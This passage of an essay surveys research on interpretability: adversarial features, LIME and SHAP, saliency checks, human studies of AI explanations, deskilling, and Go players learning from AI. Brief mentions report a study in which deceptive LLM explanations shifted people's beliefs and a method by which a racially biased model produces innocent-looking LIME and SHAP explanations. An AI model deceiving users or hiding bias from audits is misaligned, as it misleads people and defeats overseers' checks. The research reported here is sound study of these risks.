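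These figures aren't a clean comparison of the two versions, because the tests used different hospitals and may have counted sepsis differently. The second version's inputs also include drugs the patient has already received, so some of its accuracy could come from detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection, and the AUC doesn't measure how much. Even so, this product's history is some evidence against the view that readable models are safer, because the version with the simpler form failed and the product improved as it became more complex.

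### Training on patterns that look like noise

In all these cases, people could see that the pattern was misleading once somebody pointed it out. The problem is harder if a network relies on patterns that are useful but mean nothing to people.

Some evidence of what opaque models have learned comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. In one case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a cat as guacamole. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change something that helps to classify pictures. Many researchers had regarded the errors as glitches.

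They define a feature as any number that can be calculated from a picture. Let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let f(x) be the feature's value for picture x. Then a feature is

- useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each picture

Suppose a measure of ear shape has an average of 0.8, which an adversary can reduce only to 0.7. Suppose also that a faint pattern of pixels has an average of 0.5, which an adversary can reduce to −1.5. Both are useful, but only ear shape is robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

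Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful features of the fragile kind by building a training set in which only those features could help. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the collection. It classified 95.3% of the test photographs correctly.
2. They gave each training photograph a new target class. In one version they picked the target at random. In the other they moved every class along by one, so that every bird became a "cat" and every deer became a "dog".
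3. They altered each photograph in 100 small steps, each chosen to make the network more confident in the target class. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and they limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5. Spread evenly, that would change each number by about 0.009, which people can hardly see.
4. They labelled each altered photograph with its target class. To a person, the result was a picture of a bird with the label "cat".
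5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
6. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These are the shares of ordinary test photographs that the networks classified correctly:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine animal groups |
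|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels moved by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. In the last row, a network that relied on what people can see would do worse, because it would have learned to call birds cats. A network could label real photographs of cats correctly only by learning the faint patterns that the alterations had added to the birds and finding the same patterns in those photographs.

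Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a network that relies on such patterns can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. An explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers would leave out part of what the network uses. Researchers can make a network rely less on fragile patterns by training it on altered photographs with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on altered photographs from 0% to 70.9% but reduced accuracy on ordinary ones from 95.3% to 90.8%.

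### Are the patterns real?

The random-label result is weaker than it first looked, because *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the alterations also added faint traces of robust features. A simple model using only ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set. The same method got 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the version with labels moved by one, so that version is the better evidence.

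*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some alterations are glitches. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. Those he found fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, while ordinary alterations fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the retraining experiment with his alterations, the resulting network got 2.8% of ordinary photographs right. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

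In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. They then estimated how common each kind is by checking whether an alteration that fools one network also changes the output of four others. With the smallest alterations they tried, nearly two-thirds of those that fooled the first network had little effect on the others, which suggests they were glitches. With alterations eight times as large, almost none were of this kind.

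So some of the patterns help with photographs the network has never seen, but it is less clear what they represent. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a feature of cats should be useful however a network learns. They tried three methods that train without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. With the worst-performing method, pictures containing only fragile features gave 31% of the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, while pictures with robust features gave at least 79% under all three methods. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile patterns as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

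This shows that the patterns are narrow, though they may still be real correlations. A more basic reason for doubt is that the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If the people who assembled the collection left some trace in the pictures of each class, a model could use it to classify the test photographs correctly, just as a model can use a hospital's mark to classify X-rays from the same hospital.

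*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue instead that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Suppose the feature for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An alteration that raises each of those features by 0.1 raises "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5. The alteration looks like noise because it mixes many unrelated features. On this view, the retrained network learned from scrambled traces of ordinary features, and there may be no hidden cat pattern for people to discover.

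Gorton and Lewis showed in small artificial networks that more superposition makes a network easier to fool, and that training a network to resist altered inputs reduces superposition. They could test only the second effect in a full-sized image network, and only indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but doesn't claim it is the only cause.

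People are slightly sensitive to these alterations too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. With unlimited time, people chose the version altered to look like a cat to a network about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. The effect was reliable in three experiments with almost 400 people each. Some of these patterns therefore affect human perception, although nobody could put them into words or teach them to a student. Networks can also identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, so useful patterns that experts hadn't noticed also occur outside collections of animal pictures.

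### Which faults would testing have caught?

In a talk, Caruana (2017) concluded from the pneumonia case that a hypothetical medical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

Most of the faults in this section don't support such a strict rule. Researchers tested the COVID-19 networks at other hospitals and discovered that they relied on shortcuts, without having to read the weights. The same goes for the sepsis score. Even with the formula, a doctor could hardly have worked out that it would miss two-thirds of cases, since that depends on the patients as well as the weights.

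Sánchez describes another fault that outsiders found by testing. An American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. It predicted cost well, but hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so it passed over many Black patients who needed help. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing its scores with measures of illness in 49,618 patients. In their simulation, predicting illness instead raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A fully readable formula for cost could have had the same flaw, and people would have needed to ask what it was predicting to notice.

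A test at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. If very ill patients lie down for their X-rays everywhere, a network that judges illness by whether the patient is lying down will still pass the test.

The asthma rule would probably have passed too. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while 5% of those with asthma die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk is correct at every hospital that sends them to intensive care. Correcting the rule would make the model look less accurate, because the asthmatics in the test data received intensive care. The error would appear only once hospitals acted on the model and sent asthmatics home. A clinical trial could detect the error, but some of the patients in it might die.

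This is a good argument for having an expert examine a model before anyone acts on it, but the expert doesn't necessarily have to read the model. Doctors could have entered the same patient into the neural network twice, with and without asthma, and compared the two risks. This check is easy for 46 inputs, but it would be tedious for all 1,035 pairs of them and is impractical for the thousands of pixels in an X-ray. A readable model makes the check much easier and shows experts things they wouldn't have thought to ask about, such as the missing heart rates.

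Either way, somebody has to recognise a wrong answer. The asthma rule looked absurd to the researchers because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A later generation of doctors who had learned what they knew about pneumonia from models trained on such records might have believed the rule.

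## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge and learn

Suppose a hospital gives its dermatologists a network that flags suspicious moles, then adds a feature that highlights the part of each photograph that most influenced the network's decision. The hospital could check whether the dermatologists now trust the network more, or whether they miss fewer cancers when they use it. It could also switch the network off for a week and see whether they have become better at spotting cancers on their own.

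A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, though people often assume it does. A persuasive explanation can make someone trust a wrong answer, and a doctor who copies a good network makes good decisions without learning anything. The quality of joint decisions matters most to today's patients. Only the last test, which measures what people know after the model is taken away, directly shows whether models erode a profession's knowledge.

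### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular post-hoc methods. Both explain one prediction at a time, and they work on any model because they only need to run it and don't need access to its internals.

LIME invents cases similar to the one in question, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. It looks for the linear model with the lowest value of

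sum over invented cases of (model's output − linear model's output)² × closeness + complexity

LIME gives more weight to invented cases that closely resemble the real one, and measures complexity by the number of inputs the linear model uses. Suppose a model gives everyone up to age 60 a risk of 5%, and adds one percentage point for each year after that. LIME would report that each year of age adds a point for a 75-year-old, and that age makes no difference for a 40-year-old. For someone of exactly 60, with invented ages spread evenly on both sides, it would report half a point a year, which is too high for ages below 60 and too low for ages above.

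*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. SHAP starts from the model's prediction with all the inputs hidden, then reveals them one at a time and records how the prediction changes. It hides an input by filling in values from other people. The changes depend on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

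Suppose a model estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death from two inputs, confusion and fast breathing. The estimate is 10% if the model has neither input, 20% if its only input is that the patient is confused, 30% if its only input is that the patient is breathing fast, and 60% if it has both.

| Order | Points added by confusion | Points added by fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion first | 10 | 40 |
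| Fast breathing first | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 20 | 30 |

The SHAP values add up correctly, since 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. But a different model, which gives 30% for confusion alone, 40% for fast breathing alone and 60% for both, also has SHAP values of 20 and 30 for this patient. In the first model each sign increases the risk that the other adds, while in the second their effects just add up. A doctor who saw only the SHAP values couldn't tell which model had produced them.

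Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit for a prediction among the inputs has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists these as local accuracy (the contributions add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent input gets no credit) and consistency (an input's credit doesn't fall if the model comes to depend on it more). Calculating the exact contributions takes a lot of computation because the number of input combinations doubles with every input, reaching about 70 trillion for the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data. Software therefore approximates the contributions, typically by assuming that the inputs are independent, which medical measurements rarely are.

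### Whether the explanation matches the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test of faithfulness for saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that Emily Sullivan cites as a reason to think neural networks aren't fully opaque. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

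Maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any network. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Some others were harder to judge by eye. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, even though the map's signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original.

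Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it describes them correctly. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work by Yona and Greenfeld finding that the results also depend on the data, so researchers shouldn't use this test alone to compare methods. The test also doesn't cover LIME or SHAP on tabular data. The clearest warning about those is *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), which showed that a model can judge defendants purely by race while both methods produce explanations that look innocent. An explanation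 therefore can't establish that a model is fair if its owner has something to hide.

Researchers have proposed many scores for the quality of explanations, but these can fail too. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six such scores rated them as worse. Two of the scores, which reward simplicity, rated the damaged version as better. They also found that no explanation method was best overall. SHAP did best on real data, where the inputs were correlated, but an older method that plots average effects did slightly better when the inputs were independent.

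### What a faithful explanation leaves out

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if a model predicted perfectly and an explanation described it perfectly, scientists couldn't conclude that the world works the way the model does. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model matches the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

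For example, a network could predict whether it is raining from street camera images by detecting umbrellas. It might be very accurate, and an explanation that highlighted the umbrellas would be faithful, but we already know that umbrellas don't cause rain. A biologist who sees SHAP highlight an unfamiliar protein has no such knowledge, and needs an experiment or an independent theory to find out whether the protein is a cause.

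Oh and Jin do think explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as scientists have some outside reason to take them seriously. That seems right, and mathematicians used a neural network in roughly this way to find a theorem about knots.

### Trust is easy to raise

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A rise in trust therefore doesn't show that an explanation has helped people judge or learn.

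People sometimes barely look at the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study designed on the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed that this assumption was wrong. Experiments that measure only the effect of offering an explanation may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of reading one.

### Readable models and strange apartments

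*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

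In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups with a model. The difference works out to about 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its figures.

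The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised the price by $700,000, far too much for so small a home. People who saw the formula could have spotted the mistake, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see it, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment with lower prices, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction.

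In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of rooms was unusual. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the formula did worse again, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

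The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so a trained valuer might behave differently. The researchers also mention that they chose the strange apartment by reading the formula and working out where it would fail. So the formula helped people who studied it in advance to look for faults, but not people who had to price one apartment after another. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma rule in a similar way, by inspecting their pneumonia model.

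### When explanations improve joint decisions

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI that was wrong about one in five of them. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the mazes were hard. A plausible reason is that explanations help when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out, which fits Le's model of when people bother to check. An explanation of why a defendant has a high risk score does not make the score checkable in this way. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes an experiment in which people predicted reoffending and income. An AI's predictions made them more accurate, but adding LIME explanations made no further difference.

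A machine's help can also improve doctors' decisions even when no one has shown that the doctors understand the machine. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. But in a trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, wrong AI advice misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI.

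### Predicting the machine without knowing its rule

People must understand an explanation before they can learn from it what a model has found. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this understanding with 200 graduates, using a task where prior knowledge couldn't help. Participants saw wiggly lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random wiggles elsewhere looked similar, so people needed the explanation, which highlighted the stretch that mattered. After 20 practice rounds in which they learned the AI's answer, participants predicted its answers for 20 new lines.

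The researchers varied how much of the highlighting fell in the right place.

| Highlighting in the right place | AI's answers predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so explanations that were 70% correct were nearly useless. Even perfect explanations helped only some people. The 51 participants who received them tended either to do very well or to stay near chance, and 31 described a wrong pattern when asked what the AI was detecting, including some who had predicted its answers accurately.

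The participants couldn't reliably judge their own understanding either. Their ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. The session took about 12 minutes, and people might do better with more practice or with lines that meant something to them. But real post-hoc methods rarely give perfect explanations, and users can't see how inaccurate the explanations are.

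### Learning about food from an AI

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured learning directly. They showed people pairs of meals and asked, for example, which contained more fat. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, and each fact came up three times with different meals. The first question tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested them again without help.

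The researchers scored improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 50% to 60% correct would score 0.2. Each of three experiments compared one kind of AI help with two kinds of feedback that didn't involve AI. One kind of feedback told people only whether their answer was correct, and the other also explained why.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Learning | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" | Learning from an explanation after answering |
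|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, but only after a first answer | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time. But when the AI recommended a meal and explained why, people learned no more than if they had been told only whether they were right. Making them answer first didn't increase learning. They learned more only when the AI gave them the relevant fact and left them to work out the answer, and a repeat of that experiment confirmed this. For someone who starts at 50%, the difference between the first and last rows is roughly the difference between ending at 60% and ending at 67%.

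Gajos and Mamykina think that people given an answer don't process the reason for it. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from the explanation-only design (0.388) than people who don't (0.255). The screen layout may also have contributed to the learning, because arrows pointed to the explanation in that design and to the recommended meal in the others.

The study has two larger limits. Participants took the last test within minutes, so the study doesn't show what they remembered a week later. And the explanations were facts about food, not accounts of how a model reached its answer. People might learn much less from a list of SHAP values, even if they studied it carefully.

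### Wrong reasons for right answers

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong explanations affect people who receive correct advice. They divided 160 people into four equal groups and asked them to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. Three groups got correct advice from GPT-4o, one without explanations, one with correct explanations, and one with wrong explanations that described features of a different style. Everyone then classified six more buildings alone and described each style in their own words.

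| Help | Accuracy with the help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in later accuracy among the three groups that had worked with AI, so their data don't really support their conclusion that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task alone. All three groups did better afterwards than people who had worked alone, but this comparison is biased in the AI's favor. The AI's advice was always right, so it gave people the correct answers, while those working alone never found out which of their answers were correct.

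The descriptions are more worrying, because people who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had received only advice, although not significantly worse than the other two groups. If larger studies confirm this result, professionals could keep answering correctly while teaching their students incorrect reasons.

Explanations that compare the AI's choice with the answer the person would probably have given seem to teach well (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2024). But learning is easy to mismeasure. Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students different kinds of AI support and concluded that the kind of support affected how much they learned. A reanalysis, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), points out that "positive" was the right answer to every case in the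 key part of the later test, so students who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would have appeared to learn.

### After the chatbot is gone

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) summarises two more recent experiments, both with chatbots. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Wiles and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants, who did data-science tasks better while they had it. Afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources, though the summary doesn't indicate that they knew less.

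*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 585 people. Participants given AI solved more problems at first. After the researchers took it away, they solved an average of 71% of the last three problems, fewer than people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, though that difference wasn't statistically significant overall.

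*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, found no harm when people answered follow-up questions without the AI assistant they had just used. Less educated participants did modestly better on these questions if they had used the assistant earlier. The questions came right after the task and were about it, so the experiment couldn't show whether any of the benefit lasted.

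Longer studies tend to have weaker designs. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items better while talking to an AI, but their accuracy on new items without it fell over four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the decline may have come from harder items or bored participants. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students' answers to mathematics problems for eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25% for problems that AI could easily do, relative to problems that it couldn't. This would take a student from 70% correct to about 64%. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 2% to 44%, and the study didn't record which students had used AI to practise.

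*Althea* (2026) compared a fact-checking AI that delivered verdicts with one that guided people's own reasoning. It tested 961 people, with a second round ten days after the first. It describes a trade-off between accuracy and how much of the work people do themselves, and reports that the guided version had the more persistent effect on behaviour.

Together with the hints and the food experiments, this suggests that people retain more when they have to work something out themselves. That fits the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which knowledge depends on effort. But this is evidence about what the machine gives people, not about whether they can understand how it works. Doctors might learn as little from a fully intelligible score that gives them the answer as from a black box.

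A pilot study that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention in a footnote comes closest to a direct comparison. Participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two-input formula on earlier apartments made first guesses closer to the model's predictions than the other participants did. They had apparently absorbed the formula's price per square foot and its price for each extra bathroom, which was $350,000. The researchers called this learning a possible benefit of simple, transparent models, but they redesigned the experiment to prevent it because it would have spoiled their measure of how far people follow advice.

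## What happened to Go players and endoscopists who worked beside stronger machines

Most experiments on learning from AI last minutes or weeks, and participants usually have little at stake. Professional Go players have worked beside stronger machines for years, and their income depends on how well they play. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Lee said the program's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones.

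Professionals then learned from machines in two stages. At first they had only AlphaGo's moves, and they argued about what the stranger ones were for. DeepMind never released the program, though in May 2017 it published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The second stage began in 2017 with open-source programs that anyone could download. A player could enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, its estimate of the chance of winning after each, and the sequence it predicted would follow. Players could also try their own moves and see how much each one reduced that estimate.

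The programs in both stages relied on neural networks that nobody could understand. The two releases differed in how much players could learn about a position by querying the program, so they form a rough natural experiment.

### The Human-AI Gap

To measure what players learned, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, to grade about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move they calculated

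Human-AI Gap = estimated chance of winning after the program's preferred move − estimated chance of winning after the player's move

The program Leela Zero estimates the player's chance of winning after the move it would choose and after the move the player chose. If those chances are 52% and 49%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap is zero when the player picks the program's move. The average gap was 3.5 points, but half of all moves had a gap below 1.7.

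The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in each player's first 50 moves. Professionals played no better than before from the 51st move to the 140th. Positions late in a game rarely resemble those in previous games, so players may have had little they could study in advance for that stage.

Players might have improved for some other reason around 2017, so Shin and colleagues looked for professionals who had little access to the new programs. South Korea requires men to serve 18 to 24 months in the military. While serving, players spend most of their time on base, without a powerful computer, and can enter at most one tournament a month. The gap in quality between these players' moves and the programs' moves stayed roughly flat.

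An earlier version of the study, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compares the two groups directly. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the gap of players with access fell by 0.08 points more than the gap of players in the military did, which was not statistically significant. After Leela Zero's release, the difference was 0.28 points. Because this difference applies to every move, over 50 moves it adds up to about 14 points of winning chance against an opponent who has learned nothing. Military service itself doesn't seem to explain the result, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not fall significantly behind the others.

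The players learned from Leela Zero and were also graded by it, so someone who had merely learned to imitate its choices would score better even where those choices were wrong. But the measure does track winning, since winners had an average gap of 3.43 points, compared with 3.88 for losers.

### Whether a win estimate is a reason

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from the AI's moves alone but later learned from seeing its reasoning process. Other explanations fit the data. The open-source programs also let every professional practice at home, all day, against a superhuman opponent, which might have helped even if the programs had shown only their moves. Players may also have needed more than 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, in which case some of the later improvement was due to AlphaGo.

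The evidence that players learned nothing from AlphaGo is also weak. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from a fall of about 0.34 points to a rise of 0.18, so it includes the 0.28-point fall measured later. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates Leela, the first program that professionals could use themselves, to February 2017. The two periods therefore overlap, because players had some access to such a program during the last eight months of the period in which Shin and colleagues treat them as having only moves to learn from.

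Choi and colleagues, who studied players using the same kind of software, write that AI "does not explain". If the program estimates a 52% chance of winning with one move and 47% with another, the player knows which to choose but not why. The sequence of moves the program expects to follow is more informative. It might show that after the second move the opponent can cut off and capture a group of stones. A human teacher would explain the mistake in much the same way, by playing out the refutation on the board. The player still has to work out what the sequence means and which other positions it applies to.

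None of this reveals how the network arrived at 52%, but the software makes it easy to question an opaque model repeatedly, much as doctors could have entered the same pneumonia patient into a neural network with and without asthma. Go therefore seems to show that experts can learn a great deal from a model they can't follow, provided they can put their own questions to it and know enough to interpret the answers. We can't tell how much they learned from the win estimates, the continuations or the practice, because the software provided all three at once.

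### Better moves and newer ones

Players might have improved just by memorising the programs' openings. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), tested this on 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They graded the first 60 moves of each game with a different program, KataGo. The quality of play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply.

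They also recorded the move at which each game first departed from all previous games in the database. If the first nine moves of a game have occurred before in that order but the first ten have not, the tenth is the game's novel move. Novel moves had been coming later and later, since every new game adds known sequences, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

Novel moves also came much closer to other moves in quality. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, they scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves before the strong programs arrived and about 0.09 points lower afterwards. But this doesn't show that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open. Each game has just one novel move by their definition, so novel moves make up less than 2% of the data. The moves after it count as ordinary, even though they are also played in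 unprecedented positions.

The case against pure memorisation is stronger. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games are already unique by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, which is when a memorised sequence stops being useful. Some of the moves that differed from KataGo's choice could still have been memorised, since players may have learned them from another program. Even so, it's hard to explain all of these results unless players had learned something general enough to use in positions they had never seen.

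### Fewer openings

While individual games became more original, professionals came to rely on a smaller set of openings. Go players have long studied joseki, standard corner patterns meant to leave both sides equally well off. Choi and colleagues tracked corner patterns, which they define as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021.

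For about 15 years, the four most common patterns had made up between 8% and 13% of play. After Leela's release, the top four made up as much as 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen games used the same pattern rose from about 0.5% to 5%. The previously dominant patterns soon went out of use. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never appeared before 2017, reached 18.7% of play.

The new patterns are better balanced than the old ones, by the programs' estimates. Professionals therefore learned that some of what they had taught for generations was wrong and replaced it with apparently better patterns, but the range of patterns they played shrank. This is compatible with the rise in novel moves, because each pattern covers only one of the board's four corners, and players can combine a few standard patterns into whole-board positions that nobody has seen. Players also spent less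 of their clock time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where preparation helps less.

The strongest players changed most. By 2021 ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their choices, so only very good players can work out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it. If that's right, even in Go opacity makes new knowledge harder for weaker players to use. But top players may also have studied the programs more, since they earn the most from winning and had no stronger human to teach them.

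A companion study by some of the same researchers seems to conflict with this result. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025), a summary from the University at Albany, reports that across nearly 750,000 moves, weaker professionals improved most and younger players adapted faster than older ones. Both results can be true, because one concerns which openings people play and the other concerns how good their moves are. A player already close to the program's standard can change every opening and still have little room to improve.

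It is hard to say whether the narrowing did any harm. Players lose little by forgetting an inferior opening, but professionals used to test many patterns against one another, and now nearly everyone defers to the win estimates of similar programs. If those estimates are wrong about a neglected pattern, fewer people are playing it who could notice the error.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

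Professional Go players can't use the machine when they compete, so they still benefit from understanding the game themselves. In terms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse, the machine didn't remove the reward for effort. Doctors, by contrast, can use the machine while they work.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if left in place. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software watches the video and marks suspected polyps on the screen. In 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by an average of about 8 percentage points while it was on.

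*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. The comparison leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

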